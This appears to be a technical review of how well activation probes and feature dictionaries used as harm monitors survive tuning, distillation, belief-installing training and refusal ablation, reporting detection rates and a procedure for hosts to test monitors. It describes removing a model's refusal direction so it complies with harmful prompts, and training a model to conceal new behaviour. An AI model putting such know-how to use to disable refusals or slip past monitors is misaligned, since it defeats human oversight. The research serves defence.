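David and colleagues found a repair for the last-token probe that takes little compute. The host appends a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, reads the activations at the end of that text, and then discards this branch of the computation so that the model answers the original message. After they retrained the probe with the extra text, the small errors lowered its score by only 0.6 points. Training the original probe on misspelt examples instead left a loss of 3.7 points.

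A host comparing an original model with an altered one should therefore run the same prompts through both, including any errors. Otherwise, a difference in spelling between two test sets could lower the monitor's score by 12 points, and the host would attribute the drop to the alteration.

### Where probes beat the text

The sceptical results show what many probes learned from their training data, but not that activations contain nothing else. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on both harmful and harmless datasets, so the probes had missed a distinction that the models could make. Schwarz found that training on labelled pairs recovered the distinction between harmful and legitimate requests on all three models where he tried it. A probe trained only on AdvBench and Alpaca doesn't have to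 learn that distinction, because topic alone separates the two datasets.

Maruyama and Pace's results also point to a signal beyond vocabulary. On Wang and colleagues' harmful prompts and their cleaned versions, AUROC was near chance in the randomly initialised model and generally rose during training. The prompts' vocabulary did not change, so the improvement must come from what the model learned.

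With the full stops removed, Llorente-Saguer's probes separated three harmful datasets from the safe XSTest prompts with an average AUROC of 0.975 to 0.998. This is weaker evidence than Tsatsos's comparison on XSTest, because the harmful and harmless prompts still came from different sources.

How much a probe improves on word counts depends on the task. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) reports that word counts alone reach an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic text and jailbreaks, which leaves little room for improvement. On sentiment, where meaning can depend on how words combine ("not bad" is praise), a method that reads activations reached 0.97, compared with 0.83 for word counts. A harm probe should therefore help most with requests whose harm also depends on how the words combine.

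*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tries to make better use of the model's existing ability to tell inputs apart by appending an instruction to classify the input before reading the activations. The resulting probes transfer better between datasets, even when the labels in the instruction are meaningless. The paper doesn't claim that these probes detect true harmfulness.

Word counts are also a weak baseline. A host could instead run a separate language model trained to classify text, which changes to the monitored model can't affect either. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, two such classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, caught 93% and almost 100% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 80% for the probes, but they needed much more computing power. But Fomin found that probes did better than Llama Guard and two other text classifiers, at the same false positive rate, on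 hidden instructions and on attacks against models that use tools. Part of that lead may be because some of the text classifiers can't take in the description of the available tools.

### How to run the check

A host can do all of this on the original model, before anyone alters it:

1. Collect matched prompts that share a topic and wording but differ in what they ask for, and remove differences in punctuation and formatting between sources. Put some pairs in the training data and keep others for testing, without ever splitting a pair between the two.
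2. Train a text-only classifier on the same split as the probe, using words and short character sequences, and report the probe's margin over it. With few examples this baseline is too easy to beat. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, its AUROC on toxic text rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000, so it's worth training a second version on all the labelled text available.
3. Keep at least one dataset out of every decision, including the choice of layer. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) fixes the layer by a rule before looking at the test data, and compares each attack with a clean twin. If there are several datasets, leave each one out in turn, as Fomin did.
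4. Run benign prompts with alarming words at the threshold the monitor will actually use. XSTest and OR-Bench are a start, but a host with customers in security, medicine or moderation should add harmless requests from their daily work.

If the probe doesn't beat the text-only classifier on the unseen dataset, the host should use the classifier, which costs less and doesn't depend on the model's weights. If the probe does beat it, the host can run the same prompts through each altered copy of the model and measure how much of the probe's advantage remains.

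## Reusing a monitor after instruction tuning or distillation

Instruction tuning and distillation are mild tests of a monitor, but they can still change a model greatly. A host that fitted a probe before such training needs to know whether it can keep using the probe.

### How to run a transfer test

The test compares a frozen probe with a refitted one on the same altered model. Tsatsos ran it in four steps:

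1. Fit a probe on the original model at one layer, and choose that layer using the training prompts only.
2. Run the test prompts through both models as exactly the same tokens. Tsatsos used raw text without a chat template, because a base model has none.
3. Read the altered model's activations at the same layer, average them over the same tokens, and score them with the original probe.
4. Fit a second probe on the altered model, at the same layer and with the same training prompts, and score the same test prompts with it.

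In the third step the probe's scaling has to stay frozen too. Entries of an activation vector differ greatly in size, so Tsatsos subtracted each entry's mean over the training prompts and divided by its standard deviation before fitting the probe. The full calculation is

score = w·[(x − m)/s] + b

where m holds the means, s holds the standard deviations, and the division is entry by entry. Both lists come from the original model. Computing them again on the altered model would already be a small refit, and the result would no longer describe the monitor that the host actually has.

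Without the fourth step, a host can see the frozen probe's score rise and miss that a newly fitted probe would do better. Tsatsos's probe had an AUROC of 0.899 on the base version of Qwen2.5 14B and 0.926 on the chat version, but a probe fitted on the chat version reached 0.951. Instruction tuning had made harmful prompts easier to separate from harmless ones, and the frozen probe captured only about half of the improvement.

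### Four base models and their successors

Tsatsos applied the test to four base models, each with two successors. One successor was the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from the base, and the other was the chat model that the base model's developer released. The prompts came from XSTest. Tsatsos sorted them into eight groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other seven. In the table, rotation is the angle between the base model's harm direction and the successor's, each computed as a difference in means.

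| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: frozen | Distilled: refitted | Distilled: rotation | Chat: frozen | Chat: refitted | Chat: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 35° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 34° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 31° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17° |

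Moving the probe from a base model to a successor changed its AUROC by −0.011 to +0.027. The frozen probe did worse than the refitted one in all eight cases, but only by 0.006 to 0.033.

The results were similar on the OR-Bench prompts, which Tsatsos never used for training. The frozen probe's AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 relative to the base model. On the distilled models, it came within about 0.02 of the refitted probe's. Among the chat models, the refitted probe scored about 0.06 higher for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, but the frozen probe scored higher for Qwen2.5-Math, at 0.763 against 0.735.

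The choice of layer made little difference. When Tsatsos fixed one layer per family in advance, the changes on XSTest ranged from −0.019 to +0.027. A simpler difference-in-means reader, tried at every layer of every network, lost at most 0.030.

XSTest has only 450 prompts, so these estimates are rough. The 95% intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045, and they are too narrow because any two rounds of the test share most of their training data. Tsatsos therefore claims only that the observed accuracy is similar, not that the probes are equivalent. The agreement across four model families and two sets of prompts is stronger evidence than any single interval.

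The chat models received bare prompts, but a live service wraps each request in a chat template. A probe that reads activations from live traffic would need the same test with the template applied.

The probe has not yet been properly tested on models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Tsatsos tried it on three or four models that other researchers had trained from these bases by reinforcement learning alone, and its AUROC moved by at most 0.002. This doesn't show that the probe can tolerate changes in the activations, because the activations had hardly changed. Their cosine similarity with the base model's was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models.

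The frozen probes raised more false alarms on the distilled models than on the base models, even though their AUROCs were similar. At the default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Since the ranking of prompts had barely changed, scores probably rose for harmful and harmless prompts alike.

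### How unusual a rotation of 30° is

To test whether the rotation of 30° or more after distillation was specific to the model's representation of harm, Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from dividing the eight prompt groups into two halves in every possible way. The other three were based on whether a prompt starts with "How", whether it has a capitalised word after the first, and whether it is longer than the median.

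Distillation rotated the control directions about as much as the harm direction. The harm direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group-split controls in three families and less than all of them in Qwen2.5-Math, with margins of about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the harm direction in every family. Distillation seems to rotate most directions in these models by about 30°, so a host that measures such an angle has no reason to suspect tampering with safety in particular. Tsatsos did not run the controls on the chat models.

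The angle also depends on how the activations are scaled. A few entries in the residual stream have very large values, which dominate any cosine unless they are scaled down. Without scaling, the cosine for Qwen2.5-Math ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 (angles of 51° to 8°) depending on which prompts Tsatsos left out. Tsatsos therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before measuring the angle.

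### Small chat models, and the failure in Gemma 3

Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test on smaller models, pooling over the whole bare prompt and fitting a difference-in-means direction on each base model. The table compares how well that direction and one fitted on the chat version performed on the chat version.

| Family | Angle, base to chat | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, refitted | TPR at 1% FPR, frozen | TPR at 1% FPR, refitted |
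|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 | 17.5% | 75.1% |

Reusing the monitor lowered AUROC by at most 0.010 in three model families. In Gemma 3, AUROC fell by 0.057 to 0.922, and the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from three in four to about one in six. An evaluator who checked only AUROC might still accept the monitor, since 0.922 is higher than most of the AUROCs that Tsatsos measured on harder prompts.

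A new threshold would not fix this. Llorente-Saguer calculated each TPR from the chat model's own scores, using the threshold that flagged exactly 1% of its harmless prompts, so each TPR already reflects the best threshold for that false-positive rate. Under the frozen direction, most harmful requests no longer scored above the highest-scoring harmless ones. The information was still in the chat model, because a direction fitted on that model recovered it.

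The AUROC understates the damage. If both classes' scores formed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.92 would correspond to a TPR of about 37% at a 1% FPR. Gemma 3's frozen direction had less than half that TPR.

Many monitors are first built on a chat model, so it also matters whether they transfer to the base model. In three model families, a direction taken from the chat version and applied to the base version had an AUROC within 0.005 of that of the base version's own direction. In Gemma 3, the AUROC fell from 0.969 to 0.888, and the chat version's direction caught 18% of the harmful requests.

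Llorente-Saguer doesn't explain why Gemma 3 differs. The evidence for the failure comes from one model with about a billion weights, and Tsatsos tested no Gemma models. The 73° angle is also uncertain. Llorente-Saguer doesn't describe scaling the activations, so a few very large entries may account for part of the angle, and it isn't directly comparable to Tsatsos's 35°. The fall in detection doesn't depend on how the angle is measured.

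### What the angle predicts, and why the prediction fails

A host would save a lot of work if it could measure the rotation and use it to calculate how much accuracy the frozen probe had lost. Tsatsos derives the formula for this calculation.

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, and their means lie d′σ apart. The number d′ is the class separation, in units of the spread. Take one random harmful score and subtract one random harmless score. The difference follows another bell curve, with mean d′σ and standard deviation √2·σ. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is

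AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Now suppose the harm direction in the successor lies at an angle θ to the probe's direction. Each class is a cloud of points in activation space, and the line between the centres of the two clouds has turned by θ. Measured along the probe's direction, the distance between the centres shrinks to cos θ of its full length. If the clouds are round, meaning equally wide in every direction, the spread of the scores stays the same. The frozen probe therefore keeps a share cos θ of the separation, and

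AUROC of the frozen probe = Φ(cos θ · d′/√2)

where d′ is the separation that a refitted probe finds on the successor.

Suppose the refitted AUROC is 0.93 and the rotation is 30°. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to d′/√2 = 1.476. Multiplying this by cos 30° (0.866) gives 1.278, and Φ(1.278) is about 0.90. The formula predicts a loss of 0.03, so even a rotation that looks large should do little harm. The loss is small because the cosine falls slowly at small angles and a high AUROC changes little when separation changes.

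For Gemma 3, the refitted AUROC of 0.979 corresponds to d′/√2 = 2.034. Multiplying this by cos 73° (0.292) gives 0.595, which corresponds to a predicted AUROC of about 0.72. The frozen direction reached an AUROC of 0.922, or d′/√2 = 1.419, so it kept 70% of the separation rather than the 29% the formula predicted.

The assumption that fails is the round clouds. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For a difference-in-means direction, dropping the assumption gives

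share kept = cos θ × (spread along the successor's own harm direction ÷ spread along the frozen direction)

and the second factor can make up for a small cosine. In Gemma 3 it would have to be about 2.4, if the scores are roughly bell-shaped.

To see how this can happen, suppose as an extreme case that two flat clouds of activations have centres 2 units apart along the probe's direction, with a standard deviation of 1 along that direction and almost none across it. Training then rotates both clouds by 60° about the midpoint between them, into a direction where the activations had hardly varied before. Along the probe's direction, the centres are now 1 unit apart and the standard deviation is 0.5. The centres are therefore still 2 standard deviations apart, and AUROC stays at 0.92. If the clouds had been round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the same rotation would have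 lowered AUROC to 0.76.

A monitor with a fixed threshold would still do badly in this example, because the scores have bunched towards the middle. A threshold that caught 37% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate before the rotation catches about 5% after it, even though AUROC is unchanged.

Tsatsos's distilled models loosely fit this picture. Based on the angles, the frozen probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation, and they kept 88% to 98%. For the chat models, the predictions were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Qwen2.5-Math kept 91% against a predicted 83%, while Qwen2.5 14B kept 88% against a predicted 95%. Tsatsos treats the pattern for the distilled models as exploratory because it rests on four numbers.

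A second reason for the mismatch in Tsatsos's data is that the probes were trained with logistic regression, so their weight vector w doesn't in general point along the difference in means. The rotation describes how the difference in means moved between two models, but much of that movement can be perpendicular to w, which doesn't affect the probe's score.

The angle is an even worse guide to the change in TPR at 1% FPR, the measure that operators care about. Llorente-Saguer repeated the transfer on larger Qwen3.5 models. From base to chat, the direction rotated by 17° in both the 0.8-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter models, but reusing it instead of refitting lowered TPR by 0.6 percentage points in the smaller model and 9.4 in the larger one. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the direction rotated by 16° and reuse lowered TPR by 1.8 points.

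A very large angle is still a warning, since Gemma 3 had both the largest rotation and the largest loss. The transfer test is worth running even when the angle is small, because it needs little beyond the labelled prompts that the host would use to measure the angle anyway.

### Facts that a chat model won't state

Researchers have also carried tools other than harm probes from a base model to its chat version. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested probes that predict answers a chat model normally refuses to give, such as its estimate of a country's average IQ. They wanted only to know whether the model still holds such estimates, and they do not claim that the estimates are true.

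For Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 6B, researchers gave the base version a harmless sentence that named a country, and trained a probe to predict from the activations what number the base version would give when asked about that country. They then applied the probe to the chat version's activations for the same sentence, and compared its predictions with the numbers the chat version gave under a jailbreak.

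For many questions about countries and occupations, the base model's probe did about as well as one trained on the chat model. It did much worse in other cases, particularly for political figures and invented names, but the chat model's own probe was often poor in those cases too. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the probes "sometimes" transfer, and that instruction tuning suppresses the answers without erasing the information behind them.

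This is at most supporting evidence about monitors. The probes predicted numbers and were not tested on telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Shrivastava and Holtzman also scored them by correlation, which doesn't change if every prediction rises by the same amount, so they would not have detected such a shift.

### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The features often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Python programming, and a monitor can use them as input instead of the raw activations. Training a dictionary takes far more computing than fitting a probe, so developers have more reason to reuse a dictionary than a probe.

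According to Tsatsos, Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral 7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself. When they replaced the chat model's activations with the base dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 98.85% of its ability to predict the next word, compared with 99.01% using the chat dictionary. But on the first-generation Gemma 2B, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

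In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and separated the effect of a new model from the effect of new text. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on base models reading general text. Switching to chat conversations while keeping the base model raised the share of unexplained variation by about 5%. Also switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%.

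So changing the text reduced performance more than changing the model did. The same is true of Tsatsos's harm probes. On an unchanged base model, their AUROC was 0.09 to 0.24 lower on OR-Bench than on XSTest, although OR-Bench is harder, which explains part of the gap. Moving the probes to a successor model never lowered AUROC by nearly as much. A host that sees a monitor fail on a customer's distilled model should check whether the customer's users also write a different kind of request.

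A dictionary can reconstruct activations well after tuning even if its features don't all keep their roles. Galichin and colleagues ran identical text through base and chat models and picked out the tokens whose activations differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9). These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The dictionary still reconstructed their activations reasonably well, but with different features. Of the features active at such a token in at least one model, typically only 10% to 50% were active in both.

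The shift was large for harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions in the base Gemma 2 2B model, then did the same for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. A monitor that tracked the base model's 64 features would mostly track the wrong ones in the chat model.

This was at the last token before the answer, where the decision to refuse forms. The chat model's features did largely control its refusals there. Features at the words of the request may be more stable. Even so, a host that monitors individual features needs to check each one on the altered model, because a linear probe can average out changes that switch off a single feature.

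### Probes for what a model believes

*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that applied frozen probes to models whose training had changed what they treat as true. The researchers trained the models on invented documents that describe a false state of affairs, a technique for giving a model a chosen belief or habit. Training the chat model Qwen3 14B directly on such documents had the side effect of making it treat many kinds of fictional things as real. For example, the probability it gave that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, exists rose from 3% to 53%.

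Nutter and colleagues fitted linear probes for truth on the unmodified chat model and applied them to the altered copies. On Qwen3 14B, the AUROC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after training on the documents, then rose to 0.75 after a second stage of training that taught the model to conceal its new behavior. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.84 for the unmodified model, 0.82 after the first stage and 0.80 after the second.

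These figures may have a different cause from Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 could still distinguish harmful requests, but the frozen direction no longer matched that distinction. Qwen3 14B may have become worse at distinguishing fact from fiction, in which case the probe correctly detected a change in the model. Refitting the probe helps to separate the two explanations. If the refitted probe recovers the old accuracy, the direction has moved. If it doesn't, the model may have lost the distinction, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

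Nutter and colleagues mainly propose a gentler way to install a belief, which they call grafting. They trained the base model on the documents, recorded how the weights changed, and added that change to the finished chat model. On Qwen3 14B, the frozen probes kept an AUROC of 0.75 after the first stage and 0.83 after the second, ten and eight points higher than with direct training. The same material can therefore affect a frozen probe's performance quite differently depending on the training method, so a host that knows only what a customer trained on can't predict the result.

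### Merged and compressed copies

Grafting resembles model merging, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned models by simple arithmetic. None of these researchers tested a frozen harm probe before and after ordinary merging, quantisation or pruning, which deletes weights that contribute little. Tsatsos loaded the 32-billion-weight models in 4-bit form, but compressed the base and both successors the same way, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compression. A host that serves a quantised copy should run the transfer test on that copy, because a pass on the full-precision version may not carry over.

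## Reusing a monitor after the refusal direction has been removed

Refusal ablation removes one direction from the activations, so a monitor that reads exactly that direction stops working. Other monitors lose performance by an amount that depends on a few angles, and geometry gives a first estimate of the loss.

### The geometry of the edit

Let W be a weight matrix whose output the model adds to the residual stream, and let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Refusal ablation replaces W with

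W′ = W − r rᵀW

where rᵀ is r written as a row. For any input a, the original matrix adds Wa to the residual stream. The edited one adds Wa − (r·Wa) r, which is the same output without its component along r. If every matrix that writes to the residual stream has this form, then r·x = 0 for every activation vector x.

In two dimensions, let r = (1, 0), so that the edit sets the first number of every activation vector to zero. A probe with w = (1, 0) uses only that number. After the edit, it gives every request the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

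Llorente-Saguer found an average angle of 73° between pooled and last-token directions. A probe at that angle to r has weights w = (cos 73°, sin 73°) = (0.292, 0.956). If the harmful and harmless averages lie 3 units apart along w, they differ by 3w = (0.877, 2.869). The edit removes the component along r, leaving (0, 2.869). The gap between the average scores then shrinks from 3 to 0.956 × 2.869 = 2.74, which is sin² 73°, or about 91%, of its original size. The sine is squared because the edit both shortens the difference and turns it away from w.

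The 91% figure holds if the difference between the harmful and harmless averages lies along the probe. If the averages differed only along r, the edit would erase the whole difference, and even the probe at 73° would lose all separation between them. The angle between the probe and r is therefore not enough to predict the loss.

The edit can also shift the scores. Suppose the harmless average is (2, 1), which puts the harmful average at (2.877, 3.869), and each group is spread around its average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Both averages have a positive component along r, so the edit lowers the average score from 1.54 to 0.96 for harmless requests and from 4.54 to 3.70 for harmful ones. AUROC only falls from 0.983 to 0.979, but a threshold chosen before the edit is now too high.

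| | Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 3.87 | 75% | 1% |
| After the edit, old threshold | 3.87 | 43% | 0.1% |
| After the edit, new threshold | 3.18 | 71% | 1% |

With the averages on the other side of zero along r, the scores would rise instead and the monitor would raise more false alarms.

### Why a real model can behave differently

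The calculation treats the edit as a single subtraction, but in a real model each layer computes its output from the outputs of earlier layers. Removing r from the early activations therefore changes the outputs of later layers, including in directions perpendicular to r. The class difference can grow, shrink or change direction in ways the formula doesn't cover.

Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3 in two ways and got nearly opposite results. Editing the weights reduced refusals of held-out harmful requests from 57.5% to zero. Subtracting the direction from the activations at one layer raised refusals from 62% to 78%. Of 100 requests, 33 changed from compliance to refusal and 17 changed the other way, while subtracting random directions changed none. The effect of removing a direction therefore depends on where and how it is removed, but these tests don't isolate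 the cause of the difference because they also used different layers and prompt formats.

The simple formula also fails with max pooling, which takes the highest value of each entry across tokens. The pooled vector can have a component along r even when no single token's activation does. For example, suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and a request has two tokens, whose activations after the edit are (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Both are perpendicular to r, but the pooled vector is (0.8, 0.6), whose dot product with r is 0.96.

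Llorente-Saguer measured larger rotations than the subtraction alone would cause. When Llorente-Saguer removed the refusal direction from pooled activations, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages kept about 99% of its length. This means the difference was about 82° from the refusal direction, so the removal turned it by only about 8°. Between chat models and their abliterated copies, the harm direction rotated by 11° to 42°. The comparison is rough because the measurements come from different layers, but changed inputs to later layers and the effect of pooling could explain the larger rotations.

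### Frozen probes on abliterated copies

Llorente-Saguer tested frozen probes from seven chat models on publicly available abliterated copies of those models. Each probe was again a difference in means over the pooled tokens of the bare request.

| Chat model | Rotation | AUROC, chat model | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, refitted | TPR at 1% FPR, chat model | TPR at 1% FPR, frozen | TPR at 1% FPR, refitted |
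|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 21° | 0.975 | 0.963 | 0.961 | 64.3% | 51.6% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 11° | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 82.1% | 79.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 12° | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 87.0% | 84.3% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 24° | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 90.7% | 87.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13° | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 89.3% | 85.5% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42° | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 82.7% | 74.9% | 70.1% |
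| Gemma 3 1B | 26° | 0.979 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 75.1% | 69.1% | 71.2% |

The frozen probe's AUROC was within 0.003 of the refitted probe's on every copy. The frozen probe's TPR was 2 to 13 percentage points lower on the copy than on the chat model. Refitting did not recover the loss, and on five of the seven copies the frozen probe caught more harmful requests than the refitted one, so the loss doesn't come from the direction moving away from the probe. Instead, harmful requests seem to overlap slightly more with the highest-scoring harmless ones in the edited models.

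The individual TPRs are uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for a probe fitted on the abliterated Llama ran from 73% to 92%. A fall of a few points on one model is weak evidence, but TPR fell on all seven models.

Llorente-Saguer reports that abliterated models match their chat counterparts within 0.003 AUROC. This figure fits the average of the four small families better than it fits each model. With the most accurate type of probe, refitted on each model, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.007 for Qwen2.5 to +0.003 for Llama. With a difference-in-means probe, AUROC for Qwen2.5 fell by 0.014.

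The fitting method affected detection more than the edit did. On the abliterated Qwen2.5, a refitted difference-in-means probe caught 53% of harmful requests at the layer chosen for that copy, while a probe optimised to rank harmful requests above harmless ones caught 72% at the same layer. A host whose monitor does poorly on an abliterated copy may gain more from switching to a better fitting method than from refitting the same kind of probe.

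A monitor built on the base model has to work after both instruction tuning and ablation. In three of the four small model families, it did about as well on the abliterated copy as a refitted probe. In Gemma 3, where it had already failed after instruction tuning, it caught only 10% of harmful requests, compared with 71% for a refitted probe. Ablation didn't move the harm direction closer to the base model's in any of the four families.

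Llorente-Saguer set each threshold by running harmless requests through the model being tested, so the TPRs don't show what happens when an operator keeps the original model's threshold. Llorente-Saguer also tested the abliterated copies only with pooled readings of bare requests, so a monitor that reads the last token may do much worse.

Recognition of harmful prompts outlasts the edit, possibly because it doesn't originate in refusal training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) examines what attention and the multilayer perceptron in each layer add to the residual stream. Attention moves information between tokens, and the perceptron processes each token separately. Linear probes could already tell harmful from harmless prompts in base models, while the chat models' perceptrons wrote refusal more strongly and more specifically for harmful prompts. An edit that stops the model from writing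 refusal to the residual stream need not affect information that the base model already had.

### What a perfect probe score can hide

Reblitz-Richardson also fitted probes before and after a weight edit, and the probes had an accuracy of 1.0 both times on all three models. Refusals did not fall by the same amount in each model.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Probe accuracy before and after |
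|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 47.5% | 1.0 |

These probes detect moral content in short passages, and Reblitz-Richardson refitted them after the edit. The results show that a linear classifier could still find the moral distinctions in the edited models, but not that a probe fitted before the edit would have worked, or that either kind of probe would have detected harmful requests.

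A probe can also keep an accuracy of 1.0 after an edit has greatly reduced the separation between its scores for two groups. Suppose the groups' average scores lie 10 standard deviations apart before the edit and 6 afterwards. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the error rate rises from about one in 3.5 million to one in 740, but a test with 100 items would usually give 100% accuracy both times. Reblitz-Richardson's probe scored 100% at all 25 OLMo-3 training checkpoints the study examined, so the test was probably too easy to reveal moderate damage.

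Llama's moral judgments became less accurate, even though the probe's score stayed at 1.0. At half strength, the edit had already lowered accuracy by about 8 points, while the model still refused 90% of harmful requests. Either the edited model still held the moral information but used it less, or the information became weaker, but not enough to cause probe errors. A host needs a harder test to distinguish these explanations, with matched prompts and the true positive rate measured at a low false positive rate.

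Llama may have kept some of its refusals because the edit was too limited. According to the paper, Reblitz-Richardson edited the matrices of only one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer of Llama 3 8B and nearly eliminated refusals. A copy labelled "abliterated" can therefore still refuse many requests, and a refusal probe may still work on it to some extent.

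### Subtracting a direction from recorded activations

Llorente-Saguer imitated the edit without changing the model by subtracting a direction from recorded activations and refitting the probe. On the four small chat models, some losses were far larger than those on the abliterated copies.

| Activations the probe reads | Direction removed | AUROC before | AUROC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
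| Last token, chat template | Refusal direction | 0.988–0.999 | 0.601–0.802 |
| All tokens pooled, bare request | Refusal direction | 0.968–0.991 | 0.969–0.982 |
| All tokens pooled, bare request | Harm direction | 0.983–0.992 | 0.516–0.680 |

The largest last-token loss, 0.40 AUROC on Llama, is doubtful because the paper also reports different results for what appears to be the same test. In those results, the AUROC after refitting is 0.813 instead of 0.601 for Llama and 0.788 instead of 0.729 for Gemma, which puts the loss between 0.19 and 0.27.

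Much of the damage is a mathematical consequence of removing the difference-in-means direction, which makes the average harmful and harmless activations equal on the training examples. A linear probe's average score for a group depends only on the group's average activations, so every linear probe then gives both training groups the same average score. A refitted probe can use only differences in the shape of the two distributions, or differences between the training and test requests. With pooled activations, refitted probes had a mean AUROC of 0.598.

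Llorente-Saguer takes this fall as evidence that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction. The evidence is weak because the fall could also occur if many separate features each carried part of the signal. The difference in means adds up their contributions, so subtracting it removes them all at once.

The same arithmetic explains the loss at the last token, because the refusal direction in this test is the difference in means at that token. In pooled activations, that direction is nearly perpendicular to the class difference, so removing it changes little.

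These results are therefore consistent with the high accuracy on abliterated copies. Those copies had lost the refusal direction, and the probes pooled over the bare request. In the matching experiment on recorded activations, AUROC changed by at most 0.010. In a related test that kept the original probe and pooled over requests in the chat template, removing the refusal direction lowered AUROC by at most 0.004, about the same as in the two-dimensional example.

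The large losses apply to other situations. Removing the harm direction simulates an edit aimed at what the monitor reads, whereas refusal ablation is aimed at something else. The last-token result is a warning for anyone who runs a last-token monitor on an abliterated copy, but it doesn't measure how that monitor would perform, because the later layers of an actually edited model might restore some of the difference or remove more of it. The host can find out only by running the monitor on the actual copy.

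### Asking models whether they refused

A host might ask a model whether its answer was a refusal instead of monitoring its activations. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open models, each with and without a direction removed at run time. Six were variants of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, and differed in how their developers had prepared the pretraining data, for example by filtering out unsafe text, rewriting it as educational material or tagging it as harmful.

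Each of the 20 systems answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. ChatGPT-5 classified each answer as a refusal or not, and its labels closely matched human labels on a small sample. Agnihotri and colleagues also had open models classify the answers, and concluded that models don't reliably identify their own refusals after ablation.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because all the open models that acted as judges were unedited. It shows that unedited models often misjudge answers, including those of ablated models. For example, SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all answers to harmful prompts as refusals, even some that ChatGPT-5 counted as compliance. It is still unknown whether ablation makes a model worse at recognising refusals, or whether a probe could still read a refusal from its activations. A host that wants to count refusals should use a separate judge and check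 it against human labels.

Agnihotri and colleagues also found that, after the edit, the SmolLM2 variant that combined all the safety measures still refused most harmful prompts, and Qwen3 lost no refusals. They suggest that varied safety data spreads the refusal signal across many directions. But they centred the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separately before looking for the main direction of variation, which removes the average difference between the two groups. The direction they removed may therefore not have been the refusal direction in every model.

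### Reading an unedited copy instead

In a small, informal project, a solo developer tried another arrangement with Falcon3 1B, a chat model with about a billion weights. Removing the refusal direction at run time raised the number of harmful prompts the model answered from 2 to 94 out of 100. The developer then screened prompts to the edited model with a probe that read the activations of a second, unedited copy. The probe used only 36 activation values, taken at the last token from the last six layers, and was 99.5% accurate on held-out prompts. If the probe flagged a prompt, the unedited copy generated a written verdict on it. Together, the two stages blocked 99 of the 100 harmful prompts.

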